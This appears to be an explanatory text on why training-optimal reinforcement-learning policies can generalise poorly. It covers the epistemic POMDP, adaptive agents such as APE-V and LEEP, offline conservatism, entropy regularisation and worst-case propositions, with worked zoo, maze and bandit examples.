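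Unlike peeking in every zoo, process of elimination doesn't reduce training return, so under ERM it ties with policies that do far worse on new pictures. The game is therefore evidence that training return can fail to identify the best policy, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim that the best policy may be suboptimal in every training context.

In practice, agents do make mistakes early in training, and an agent with memory might learn to change its answer after a wrong guess. But these mistakes become rare once it has memorised the training pictures, so the training return would do little to preserve the habit.

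Adding wrong guesses to the training data would not solve the problem either. After a wrong guess on a training picture, the best next action is to name the recorded label, which the agent can recall from the picture alone, so it can ignore its earlier guesses and still act perfectly. With a new picture, the agent needs to know what to do after its best guess was wrong, and it can't practise that on pictures whose labels it has memorised. Language models can also repeat an answer after learning that it is wrong, even though they have the whole conversation available as a memory.

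Memory may still help if training makes it useful. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the need to adapt could explain why recurrent networks improved generalisation in some earlier experiments.

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, tried to train agents directly to adapt. One of their tasks, Locked Doors, turns the guessing game into a navigation problem. An agent has to leave a room with only one unlocked door, and a photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset indicates which one. The agent learns *offline*, from a fixed record of earlier episodes. A memoryless deterministic agent that misreads the photograph walks to the wrong door and keeps trying to open it.

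The researchers could not simply use a standard algorithm for partially observed problems, because it needs practice episodes in which the right door is uncertain. That uncertainty exists only because the agent has limited data, and modelling it accurately is rarely feasible. Their method, APE-V, approximates it with an ensemble of value functions, which are networks that estimate the return from each action. The networks can give different estimates for a new photograph. They start each episode with equal weight. If a door turns out to be locked, the networks that predicted success there lose weight, and the agent relies more on the others.

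During training, the policy receives many different combinations of the weights as an extra input. This teaches it how to act when some of its hypotheses have failed, even though they never actually fail on the training photographs.

APE-V had the highest success rate in Locked Doors. Adjusting the weights of an ensemble that had not been trained for adaptation also raised the success rate substantially, but by less. The adaptive agent often succeeded even when only one network in the ensemble classified the photograph correctly. An agent that averaged the networks' predictions did much worse once most of them were wrong. A more cautious agent, which penalised any action the networks disagreed about, also did poorly, since one wrong network could make it avoid the right door.

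The trained agent did not use process of elimination exactly, as it tended to try nearby doors first instead of going straight to the likeliest one. This can be sensible when some guesses take more steps than others. As an invented example, suppose a door two steps away has a 40% chance of being unlocked and a door ten steps away has a 60% chance, with ten steps between them. Trying the nearer door first takes 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 8 steps on average, while trying the likelier door first takes 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 14.

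### Agents that go in circles

In an article about their work, Ghosh and colleagues describe the same failure in a maze. The agent sees the whole maze and learns to take whichever move seems most likely to lie on the shortest path. In a new maze it may misjudge a move and walk into a wall. Nothing on the screen changes, so it walks into the wall again. It may also go right at one square and left at the next, moving back and forth between them until time runs out.

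This is because the agent is deterministic and memoryless. If the maze is deterministic too, an agent that returns to an earlier state must repeat the moves it made the first time, so it never reaches the exit. An agent with memory could try a different move when it returns. Even a little randomness would eventually break the loop, though it may also take the agent off a good path.

Feedback can also make it worthwhile to try something risky before using a fallback. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues give the example of a driver who knows the main roads well but knows little about a shorter side street. A cautious driver with a fixed plan stays on the main road, while an adaptive driver tries the side street and turns back if it is blocked. Trying the side street is faster on average if the expected time saved is greater than the expected time lost by turning back.

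The same paper tested APE-V on Procgen's maze game, again with a fixed record of experience, which covered every location in the training mazes. After training on 200 mazes, an agent with no ensemble solved 96% of them but only 24% of new ones. A cautious agent solved 23% of new mazes, and APE-V solved 31%. With 1,000 training mazes, APE-V solved 79% of new ones and the other two agents each solved 75%, a difference no larger than the paper's reported margins of three to four points for these results.

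So adaptation helped most when data were scarce, but even then APE-V failed in more than two thirds of new mazes. Many of those failures may be unrelated to repeated mistakes, and the ensemble only roughly approximates the agent's uncertainty. Recovering from an error is also harder in a maze than in the guessing game. With ten labels, an agent that never repeats a guess must find the right one within ten guesses, however badly it reads the picture. In a maze, an agent that rules out one wrong move must still get a long sequence of other moves right.

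## Why limited training data leaves part of the environment hidden

A robot in a new zoo can see its whole map, and an agent in a new maze can see every wall. Fully observed problems like these always have an optimal policy that is memoryless. Yet the best policy in the guessing game relied on memory, as if some information were hidden. Ghosh and colleagues argue that some is hidden, because the agent sees its situation but can't learn all the rules that apply there from a limited training set. They formalise this idea as a decision problem called the *epistemic POMDP*.

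### From training contexts to a hidden environment

The construction starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability P(M) to each environment M the agent might face. An environment here is an entire contextual MDP. In the zookeeper example, M specifies how often each kind of zoo occurs and, for every possible zoo, where the otters live given what the map shows.

Training then supplies evidence 𝒟, which is everything the agent observed in its training contexts. Bayes' rule combines the two into a *posterior*:

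$$P(M\mid\mathcal D)\propto P(\mathcal D\mid M)\,P(M)$$

Environments that made the observations likely gain probability, and environments that conflict with them lose it.

Now imagine that each test episode takes place in an environment drawn from this posterior, and that nobody tells the agent which one it is. The resulting POMDP has:

- a state (M, s), of which the agent observes only s
- the same actions and discount factor γ as the original problem
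- a start at which M comes from P(M|𝒟) and s₀ from M's own distribution of starting states
- transitions in which s changes according to M's rules while M stays fixed
- a reward r_M(s, a), which depends on M as well as on the state and action.

The context c is part of s, so the agent sees which zoo it is in, but it can't see M, the rules that hold across all zoos. If each draw were one of the n training zoos instead of a whole environment, the expected return would be the training average Ĵₙ, and ERM would be the right way to maximise it. Drawing whole environments includes zoos the agent has never seen, along with any uncertainty about how to read their maps.

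Write J_M(π) for the expected return of policy π over the contexts of environment M. Ghosh and colleagues prove, as their Proposition 5.1, that if the real environment came from the prior, a policy's return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected test return given the training data. The proof is short:

$$J_{\mathrm{po}}(\pi)=\sum_M P(M\mid\mathcal D)\;\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t r_M(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,M,\pi\Bigr]=\sum_M P(M\mid\mathcal D)\,J_M(\pi)=\mathbb E\bigl[J_M(\pi)\mid\mathcal D\bigr]$$

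M never changes during an episode, so the expected return for a given M is J_M(π), and averaging over the draw of M gives the sum. If the real environment came from the prior and then produced 𝒟, the probability that it is M is P(M|𝒟), so the sum is also the expected test return. Because this holds for every policy, the optimal policy in the POMDP is *Bayes-optimal*, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected test return.

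Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues stress that this POMDP is only an interpretation of the objective, and that the real agent always faces an ordinary MDP. A better camera therefore wouldn't reveal M to the robot. The interpretation is useful because researchers already know a good deal about POMDPs, including that the best policies for them generally need memory.

### Two readings of the same map

Suppose a wavy line and a small fish both mark the otters' enclosure on every training map. A robot could learn to go to either symbol, and it would reach the otters in every training zoo. On a new map, the two symbols mark different enclosures.

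Two environments fit the training data. In one the otters always live at the waves, and in the other they always live at the fish. If the environments are otherwise alike, the training data is equally likely in both, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior. Suppose these are 0.7 for the waves and 0.3 for the fish. The robot has one attempt, and peeking through the windows works 95% of the time, as before.

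| Choice in the new zoo | Success if otters live at the waves | Success if otters live at the fish | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the waves | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Go to the fish | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Peek | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Peeking wins by 25 points. The robot couldn't discover this by working out the best policy for each environment and choosing between the two, because neither policy ever peeks.

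A robot that peeked only when the symbols disagreed would have a perfect training score. ERM permits this policy, as it does process of elimination, but doesn't favour it.

The average loss from the wrong choice over all zoos depends on how common such maps are. If 1% of maps are like this, a sample of 100 training zoos has a 37% chance of including none of them, and the robot then loses a quarter of a point on average by following the waves. The average loss is greater if maps can be odd in many ways, each rare. If 30% of new maps had some oddity that left the robot with the same probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, it would lose 7.5 points on average.

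### How uncertainty changes the best policy

Suppose a keeper at the gate knows which symbol to trust, and asking takes time that lowers the return by 0.02. A robot that already knew its environment would only waste time by asking. The uncertain robot gets 0.98 by asking, compared with 0.95 by peeking. A Bayes-optimal policy can therefore include an action whose only benefit is information, even though that action would be a mistake in every environment taken alone. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that a policy should explore when the expected benefit of resolving the uncertainty exceeds the expected loss of return from the action.

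The keeper's answer helps only if the robot still remembers it when the path forks. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues prove that an agent can act optimally without remembering everything, as long as it knows the current state and how its experience in the episode has changed the probabilities of the environments. Suppose a visitor who is right 80% of the time points to the fish. Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's probability by the chance that the visitor would point to the fish in that environment, which gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for the waves and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for the fish. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 37% and 63%. The fish is now a better choice than the waves, although peeking is better than either.

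An agent without memory may have to randomise instead, as with the square-root rule in the guessing game. Many successful algorithms already encourage random behaviour, but Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, argues that adding the same randomness everywhere is suboptimal and that the amount should depend on how uncertain the agent is. For example, when the map is clear, random turns would only delay the robot.

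### When a training-optimal policy is enough

Sometimes the uncertainty doesn't affect what the agent should do. If one policy is optimal in every environment consistent with the training data, no other policy can beat it on average, however likely each environment is. This would be the case if the robot knew how to find the otters but was unsure which symbol marked the penguins. ERM then loses nothing if it picks that policy, but it may instead pick another that does equally well in training, as in the cross-shaped grid.

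The same reasoning extends to near-optimal policies. If a policy falls short of the optimum by at most ε in every possible environment, its expected test return is within ε of the Bayes-optimal policy's, because no single policy can do better on average than using the best policy for each environment. A training-optimal policy that meets this condition for a small ε is good enough for most purposes.

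As in the one-guess game, ERM is safe in ordinary classification with no option to decline, provided that the classifier it selects always gives the most probable label under the posterior. If the training data rule out all environments but one, no part of the environment remains hidden.

### An older idea in a new setting

Control engineers treated unknown rules as a hidden state long before this. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) trace the approach to research on *dual control* that began with Feldbaum in 1961. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, worked on computational methods for *Bayes-adaptive MDPs*, which add the agent's beliefs to the state so that the problem is fully observed again. In the standard version, the beliefs are a tally of how often each action in each state has led to each next state. The estimated probability of a transition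 is its share of the tally for that state and action, and every step adds one to a single count. An optimal agent values an action both for its reward and for what the agent will learn from the new count.

Exact solutions are rarely feasible because the number of possible tallies grows too quickly. With five states, any of which can follow any other, the survey's formula gives 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) combinations of state and tally at a horizon of ten steps. Duff and Barto had already described the general problem as intractable in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*.

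Much of this earlier work is about how an agent should explore while it is still learning. Ghosh and colleagues use the same mathematics to explain why some agents generalise badly when they have finished training on a fixed set of contexts and face a single test episode. Their setting also differs from *meta-reinforcement learning*, which trains agents on many tasks so that they learn to adapt to new ones. As Ni, Jain and colleagues point out, the designer of a meta-learning system specifies the distribution of tasks before training, whereas a Bayesian agent with a fixed dataset must construct its distribution over environments from the data.

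Judging an agent on a single episode leaves out some of the value of information. The epistemic POMDP draws a fresh environment for every episode, but a real robot stays in the same environment, and what it learns about the symbols in one zoo would help in the next. Ni, Jain and colleagues propose evaluating agents over several test episodes and letting them keep their memory between episodes. In ten zoos where the symbols disagree, a robot that peeks every time finds the otters 9.5 times on average. A robot that asks the keeper once and then follows the right symbol finds them all ten times and loses the 0.02 only once.

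### Learning from logged data

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues extended the argument to offline learning, where even a single MDP can be partly unknown because the fixed record of past behaviour may contain little information about some actions. They again use the average return over the posterior as the objective. They prove that the best policy generally depends on history, and that in some problems even the best memoryless policy has a much lower average return.

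This result challenges *conservatism*, the usual approach in offline learning, which discourages actions that the record covers poorly. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a bandit problem, which resembles a choice between two slot machines. The record covers only machine A, which pays out half the time, and the agent has 100 plays. If the penalty for uncertainty is large enough, a conservative agent always plays A. The Bayesian agent tries machine B for a while and then settles on whichever seems better. It did slightly worse than the conservative agent when B was the worse machine and much better when B was the better one. As a rough illustration, ten trial plays on a machine that pays out 20% of the time yield three fewer payouts than ten plays on A, while 100 plays on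 a machine that pays out 80% of the time yield 30 more than 100 plays on A.

Adaptation helps less when the data don't fit several clearly different environments. APE-V, the ensemble method that did well in Locked Doors, made little difference on a standard set of simulated robot tasks. Compared with the conservative method it builds on, APE-V raised the score from 87.9 to 90.3 on one walking dataset but lowered it from 101.8 to 98.5 on a hopping one. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues think these datasets rarely support several distinct hypotheses.

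They also say that a driver whose record contains no side streets can't expect to improve on a cautious policy. But the slot-machine agent benefited from trying machine B, which was missing from its record. Its models predicted a wide range of payouts for B, some higher than A's, so B seemed worth a try. Because the record contained nothing about B, this range reflected the assumptions built into the models.

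### Where the prior comes from

The epistemic POMDP's weak point is the same dependence on assumptions. In the zoo with two symbols, the training data couldn't distinguish the waves from the fish, so the figures of 0.7 and 0.3 came entirely from the prior. The correct prior isn't even clear for a case like the maze game, which has one set of rules that nobody drew from a distribution. If P(M) is only the designer's opinion, Proposition 5.1 gives the test return the designer should expect, which may differ from the return the agent gets.

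Rough probabilities are sometimes good enough. Peeking is the best of the three choices in the table whenever both environments have a probability above 5%, so a designer who gives the waves a probability of 50% or 90% instead of 70% makes the same decision. But a designer who gives them 97% has the robot follow the waves, and if the right figure is 70%, the robot loses 25 points. ERM doesn't use a prior, but a robot that follows the waves on the new map when it could have peeked is acting as if they had a probability of at least 95%, and nothing in its training data supports that figure.

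A prior that leaves out the truth can do more damage, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero. Some theorems about Bayesian agents therefore assume that the prior gives the true model some probability, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call a "grain of truth". Suppose the otters live at a red dot that the robot never considered. Trying the waves and then the fish will fail, however carefully the robot updates its probabilities, but peeking will still work because it doesn't depend on the map.

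When the agent's observations are images, nobody can write down a prior over all the rules that might produce them or compute the posterior, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. Their algorithm, LEEP, instead trains several policies, each on a random sample of the training contexts, and treats the samples as draws from the posterior. They admit that this approximation is crude. Resampling can also miss important uncertainty. If every training map shows the waves and the fish together, so does every sample of those maps. If the waves are easier for a neural network to detect, all the policies might learn to follow them. The policies would then agree, and the robot would have no reason to peek.

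Ni, Derman and colleagues ran a larger test of approximate posteriors on 33 offline datasets, mostly of simulated robots. They trained an agent with memory on imagined experience from 100 learned models, without penalising uncertainty. On one group of 12 datasets, larger ensembles did better, with average scores of 65.9 for five models, 71.6 for 20 and 80.1 for 100. The agent outscored a memoryless version in three of the four groups of tasks and scored slightly lower in the fourth.

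The Bayesian agent set new records on seven datasets, but in every group of datasets a conservative method had a higher average score, with the smallest gap being 83.6 to 80.1. The agent was most competitive when the recorded behaviour was poor or moderately varied, and weakest when the data covered a narrow range of behaviour. As is common in this field, the researchers chose two of the agent's settings for each dataset by testing it in the real environment, so a developer with only the recorded data might get lower scores. These results show that the approach can work on realistic tasks, but not that it is generally better than conservative methods.

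An advantage of conservatism is that it doesn't require knowing the probabilities. Following either symbol might fail completely, while peeking works 95% of the time in both environments, so a robot that guards against the worst case will peek even if it doesn't know the odds are 0.7 to 0.3. But it would also peek if the waves had a probability of 99.9%, and a gambler who guards against the worst case would never try machine B.

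Ni, Jain and colleagues favour adaptive agents but accept that some conservatism may still be necessary, since learning from a fixed dataset tends to overestimate the value of actions outside it. They suggest that foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad data, could eventually supply the missing prior. They find it reasonable for offline training to provide only a stable starting point, and to leave adaptation to later learning, when the agent can interact with its environment without limit. But when interaction is scarce or expensive, they argue, an agent that has learned to avoid unfamiliar actions may never try the ones it most needs to learn about.

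## Proofs of how much a training-optimal policy can lose

In the zoo with two symbols, the robot lost 25 points by following the waves instead of peeking. Ghosh and colleagues prove in the appendix to their paper that such losses have no general upper limit. Each proof uses a small invented problem in which the agent has a posterior over possible environments, as in the epistemic POMDP, and a policy that looks sensible has a low average return.

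### Optimal in 99% of environments and worse than random

Proposition B.1 concerns a policy that is optimal in almost every environment the agent considers possible. The agent has two actions, "stay" and "switch". Staying always earns 0. Switching earns 1 in environment A and costs c in environment B, which has probability ε. An agent that always switches therefore earns, on average per step,

$$(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon c = 1-(c+1)\,\varepsilon$$

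Suppose ε is 1% and c is 199. Always switching is then optimal with 99% probability, yet it averages 1 − 200 × 0.01 = −1 per step. An agent that picks actions at random averages −0.5 because it switches only half the time. An agent that always stays gets 0. Random play beats always switching whenever c exceeds 1/ε − 1, which is 99 here.

Raising c makes the loss arbitrarily large, but the penalty has to be large compared with the ordinary rewards. A policy that is optimal with probability 1 − ε can't lose more than ε times the range of possible returns, because no other policy beats it in the environments where it is optimal. If the zookeeper's return is 1 for finding the otters and 0 for failing, a policy that is optimal with 99% probability has a success rate at most one percentage point below the best policy's. So B.1 matters for tasks with rare disasters, but hardly matters for tasks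 where every failure lowers the return by the same modest amount.

### A best policy built from actions that are optimal nowhere

In Proposition B.2, the agent chooses between staying and two different switches. Environments A and B are equally likely.

| Action | Reward in A | Reward in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Switch 2 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

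An agent that knew which environment it was in would use the right switch at every step and never stay. A memoryless agent that doesn't know which environment it is in loses 0.5 on average each time it uses either switch, so its best policy is always to stay.

As with peeking in the zoo with two symbols, no vote or average over the best policies for the two environments will produce staying. Ghosh and colleagues' LEEP algorithm therefore trains the policies together and penalises each for departing from the combined policy. They prove that an exact solution to a joint problem of this kind gives the best memoryless policy for the sampled environments, if the penalty weight is large enough. But the weight their proof requires grows with 1/(1 − γ)². For four environments, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, it is about 3,500. LEEP uses a somewhat different penalty with a weight of 1, so the theorem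 motivates the algorithm but does not guarantee its results.

B.2 also depends on the ban on memory. Suppose the agent sees its reward after each action. It can try switch 1, keep using it if it earned 1, and change to switch 2 if it lost 2. This loses 0.5 on average at the first step and earns 1 at every later step. With γ = 0.99 the expected return is −0.5 + 99 = 98.5, compared with 0 for staying and 100 for an agent that knew its environment from the start. Experimenting beats staying for any γ above ⅓, and it uses only actions that are optimal in one environment or the other.

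Memory changes B.1 in the same way. An agent that tries the switch once and stops if the result is bad has an expected return of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 199, or about 97, compared with −100 for always switching.

In the formal definition of the epistemic POMDP, however, the agent observes states and not rewards. The two environments in B.2 differ only in their rewards, so the agent cannot tell from the states which one it is in, and would still do best by staying even if it remembered every state and action. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes past rewards in the history that its agent can learn from. Which definition fits depends on the task. A robot can see whether an enclosure contains otters, but a program that recommends medicines may never get data on whether the patient recovered.

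Even an agent with memory may do best by taking an action that isn't optimal in any environment. Peeking was such an action in the zoo with two symbols, where the robot had only one attempt.

### When a bonus for randomness is exactly right

If a memoryless agent can get stuck repeating a mistake, an obvious remedy is to make it act less predictably. The standard tool is *entropy regularisation*, which adds a bonus to the reward for the entropy of the agent's action probabilities:

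$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

Entropy is 0 when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. Developers mostly use an entropy bonus to keep an agent exploring during training. Proposition B.3, a special case of a result by Eysenbach and Levine, describes a problem in which the bonus also yields the best memoryless policy for new situations.

The problem is the guessing game with a single picture. Consider a simpler training task in which the agent names one label k, receives a reward r_k and stops. Maximising expected reward plus entropy makes the probability of naming k proportional to exp(r_k). With p(k) as the probability of label k, this matches the square-root rule for the guessing game if

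$$r_k=\tfrac12\log p(k)$$

For the coat, pullover and dress, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the rewards are −0.26, −0.60 and −1.15.

However, these rewards already include the agent's uncertainty, while the real game's rewards don't depend on what the agent would believe about a new picture. Even a designer who knew the probabilities could easily choose the wrong rewards. For example, using log p(k) without the factor of ½ makes the agent guess in proportion to p, which takes more guesses on average.

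Eysenbach and Levine concede that their proof does not explain where the reward would come from. They checked the result on ten randomly generated problems with five actions each, and the agent converged to the best memoryless policy, but they had calculated the average rewards from the true probabilities. They also extend the result to agents that have to reach a hidden goal state, if some policy can end up in each possible state with the required probability.

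### When randomness everywhere fails

Proposition B.4 shows that adding randomness without regard to what the agent is unsure about can fail badly. In its example, the agent starts at the top of a tree and goes left or right at each of n levels. The goal is at the far left or the far right of the bottom row, with equal probability. If the agent reaches the goal, it earns 1 and the episode ends. If it reaches any other place in the bottom row, it earns nothing and returns to the top.

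The best memoryless policy chooses at random at the top of the tree, then always goes left in the left half and right in the right half. It doesn't need to remember its first move, because its position shows which half it is in. Half of its attempts succeed.

If the agent also has a 10% chance of a wrong turn at each of the nine lower levels of a depth-10 tree, an attempt succeeds with probability ½ × 0.9⁹, or about 0.19. It then needs 5.2 attempts on average, compared with 2 for the best memoryless policy. Uniformly random play succeeds with probability 1 in 1,024, so it needs 1,024 attempts on average.

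A deterministic memoryless agent has the opposite problem. If it always goes left, it succeeds at once in one environment and never in the other.

For a policy whose attempts each succeed with probability p, the return is

$$\frac{\gamma^{n}p}{1-\gamma^{n}(1-p)}$$

With γ = 0.999, this formula and a direct calculation for the deterministic and remembering agents give the following expected returns.

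| Policy | Depth 10 | Depth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Go far left, then far right if that fails (needs memory) | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Random at the top, deterministic below | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| The same with 10% slips below the top | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Always left | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Uniformly random | 0.09 | 0.00 |

At depth 10, the agent that slips loses only 0.03 by slipping and does almost twice as well as the deterministic agent. At depth 50, only 0.3% of the slipping agent's attempts succeed, and the deterministic agent does nine times as well. Memory adds little in either tree, although the agent can use it under the formal definition, unlike in B.2, because being back at the top shows it that the last attempt failed.

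Ghosh and colleagues prove the general version for any policy whose entropy exceeds some fixed amount in every state. As the tree gets deeper, such a policy's share of the best memoryless policy's advantage over uniform play approaches zero. But their proof keeps γ fixed, so all the returns approach zero too, and the deterministic policy's return gets closer to the best one's. With γ = 0.99 and 200 levels, the best memoryless policy has a return of 0.072, and always going left has a return of 0.067. Both kinds of policy fail seriously only when the tree is deep and γ is very close to 1.

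Eysenbach and Levine point out that entropy regularisation leaves less randomness in states where one action is much better than the rest. A small enough bonus would therefore make random mistakes rare in the lower levels of the tree. But a bonus that is harmless at depth 10 may be ruinous at depth 50, and the method doesn't adjust the bonus to what the agent is unsure about.

### Entropy bonuses in practice

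Language models face a similar problem with long chains of decisions. A model writes its answer one *token*, or word fragment, at a time, choosing from about 150,000 possibilities, most of which would make no sense. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, argue that an entropy bonus makes these senseless tokens more likely. If each token has a probability ε of being senseless, a chain of T tokens stays coherent with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ. When ε is 0.1%, this probability is 97% for 32 tokens, 60% for 512 and under 2% for 4,096.

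Their experiments with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, broadly fit this account. Mild bonuses improved accuracy when the token limit was low. On competition mathematics, every bonus they tried reduced accuracy once the limit reached 4,096 tokens. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, their strongest bonus lowered accuracy by 30 points with a limit of 32 tokens and by 64 points, to about zero, with a limit of 512.

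The bonus did little damage when its strength was well chosen. It lowered the small model's accuracy from 57.0% to 56.6% in mathematics and from 64.1% to 63.2% on Countdown. A bonus confined to tokens the model already considered plausible raised accuracy to 58.3% and 67.0%, respectively. In the main tests, the model sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 70% of the probability, which would exclude senseless tokens if their total probability was small. Some of the harm therefore probably arose during training rather than from sampling senseless tokens in the final answers.

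Placing the randomness more selectively also helped in another experiment. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematical model and scored it by majority vote over repeated answers. Its average over five benchmarks was 48.7 without an entropy bonus, 49.2 with a uniform one, and 54.6 with one limited to plausible tokens at the points where the model was least certain. In the last case, they also held the entropy near its starting level instead of maximising it, so better placement may not explain the whole gain.

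An entropy bonus can make an agent learn a worse policy even when nothing about the environment is hidden. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example with two successive choices. One first move leads to a state where a tenth of the actions give a reward of 1 and the rest give −20. The other leads to a state where every action gives −1. An agent that can reliably choose the rewarding actions should take the first route, but choosing so precisely forfeits the entropy bonus. With a bonus of weight 1, SAC, a popular entropy-regularised algorithm, learned to take the second route. The paper also proves that one can add states to a decision problem with continuous actions so that the entropy-regularised optimum is as bad as the worst policy, while the true optimum keeps its value.

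In the same paper's experiments, SAC did worse than PPO, which was run without the entropy bonus, at controlling a fast vehicle, a quadrotor and a four-legged robot. It did better on three other tasks, including one where the agent had to get around a wall. SAC and PPO differ in more than the bonus, so a better test compares SAC with a version of itself that ignored the bonus in states where it distorted the estimated values. This version did better than SAC on the vehicle and the quadrotor. The paper doesn't offer it as a practical algorithm, because checking for the distortion is unrealistic when there are many dimensions.

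### The limits of worst-case proofs

Propositions B.1, B.2 and B.4 each prove that a posterior with certain properties exists, which is enough to refute a general guarantee. A policy can be optimal in nearly every plausible environment, or act with some randomness everywhere, and still have a low expected test return. The proofs do not show how common such posteriors are in real tasks, because Ghosh and colleagues chose the rewards and probabilities to produce the failures.

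These posteriors also don't fully determine how a training-optimal policy behaves. If switching earned 1 in every training context, the policy must switch in those contexts, but ERM doesn't constrain what it does in a new context where the agent can't rule out a penalty of 199. The loss in B.1 occurs if the agent carries its habit of switching into the new context. The zookeeper example made a similar assumption, and the proof doesn't show that learning algorithms behave this way.

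A policy can also be called "arbitrarily bad" simply because the rewards can be scaled up. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) uses a problem with two states that look identical to the agent. In each state, one action earns R and moves the agent to the other state, where repeating that action loses R and leaves the agent where it is. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, an agent that always takes the same action gets at best 1 − 99 = −98. Choosing at random gives 0, and alternating between the actions gives at least 98. The paper makes these gaps as large as desired by increasing R, but that only changes the units of reward. The change in B.1 is more substantial because the penalty grows while the ordinary reward stays at 1. B.4 compares shares of an advantage, so the units cancel.

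In other constructions, the loss grows with the length of the task. *ECHO* (2026) proves that an adaptive policy can always succeed in a d-step task where policies that ignore the evidence succeed with probability at most 2^(1−d).

These failures can disappear when the numbers are milder. If the wrong switch in B.2 gave a reward of −0.5 instead of −2, either switch would average 0.25 and the agent should never stay. In a tree of depth 3 with γ = 0.999, slipping 10% of the time at each lower level reduces the return by only about 0.001. The proofs are therefore most relevant to tasks where a mistake loses much more reward than an ordinary success gains, or where a long series of decisions must all be right.

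## How the number of training contexts changes the answer

Every failure described so far depends on limited training data. As the number of training contexts grows, fewer environments remain plausible and the training average predicts test return more accurately. A standard argument from supervised learning shows how quickly ERM becomes a reasonable rule.

### The case for ERM

Suppose a developer will choose from a list of K policies written down before training, and that every policy's return in every context lies in a range of width C. For any one policy, the returns in n training contexts are independent draws with mean J(π). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, limits the chance that their average is off by more than t:

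$$P\bigl(|\hat J_n(\pi)-J(\pi)|>t\bigr)\le 2\,e^{-2nt^2/C^2}$$

The chance that this happens to at least one of the K policies is at most K times as large. Setting that total equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives

$$t=C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

So with probability at least 1 − δ, all K training averages lie within t of the true returns. This covers the ERM policy π̂ too, even though the developer picked it after seeing the sample. If π\* is now the best policy on the list, then

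$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \hat J_n(\hat\pi)-t\ \ge\ \hat J_n(\pi^*)-t\ \ge\ J(\pi^*)-2t$$

The middle step holds because ERM picks the highest training average.

For a million policies and δ = 0.05, t is about 0.21C with 200 contexts and 0.021C with 20,000. The ERM policy is therefore within 0.42C of the best policy on the list with 200 contexts, and within 0.042C with 20,000. The length of the list matters much less than the number of contexts. With 200 contexts, increasing the list from a million policies to a trillion raises t only from 0.21C to 0.28C.

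A neural network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so the formula would require about 1.1 billion contexts to bring t down to 0.1C. Networks often generalise from far fewer, so the number of policies a network could represent is a poor predictor of how badly it will overfit.

The argument has a long history in reinforcement learning. In *PEGASUS* (2013, first published in 2000), Ng and Jordan fixed a simulator's random numbers in advance so that they could score every policy on the same "scenarios". For problems with two actions, the number of scenarios needed depends on the policy class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of states on which the class can produce every combination of actions, and not on the number of states or the complexity of the dynamics. In *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (2022), Ye, Chen and colleagues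 proved a similar result for randomly drawn decision problems. A variant of ERM comes within ε of the best average return after a number of problems proportional to ln(N)/ε², the usual rate in supervised learning, where N measures the size of the policy class.

### Why the counterexamples still hold

Under the guarantee, ERM can still fall short of the best policy in its class by up to 2t, which is 42 percentage points of success with a million policies and 200 zoos. The robot that always used the map did 10.5 points worse than it would have by peeking only at scrawled maps, well within that bound. ERM's performance approaches that of the best policy in its class as the number of contexts grows, but at any fixed number another learning rule may do better.

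The same reasoning shows when ERM can safely choose a map reader. Suppose the list contains one policy that always peeks and just under a million map readers. A reader that succeeds with fewer than 95% of new maps has less than a 0.95ⁿ chance of getting n training maps right. With 328 training zoos, the chance that any such reader gets a perfect training score is at most a million times this, or just under 5%. So with 95% probability, any reader with a perfect training score is at least as good as always peeking. A robot flexible enough to memorise its maps is in effect choosing from a much longer list, so it needs more training zoos.

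The number of contexts needed also depends on how new situations vary. Suppose again that 30% of all maps have an oddity like the disagreeing symbols, and that the robot loses 25 points on such a map if it doesn't peek. Suppose also that every kind of oddity is equally common, and that meeting a kind once in training teaches the robot how to read it. If each kind appears on a fraction p of all maps, then after training on n maps the robot loses an average of 7.5 × (1 − p)ⁿ points by not peeking at unfamiliar oddities.

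| Training zoos | Loss with 30 kinds of oddity | Loss with 3,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 points | 7.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A thousand zoos are plenty in one case and almost useless in the other, although odd maps are equally common in both.

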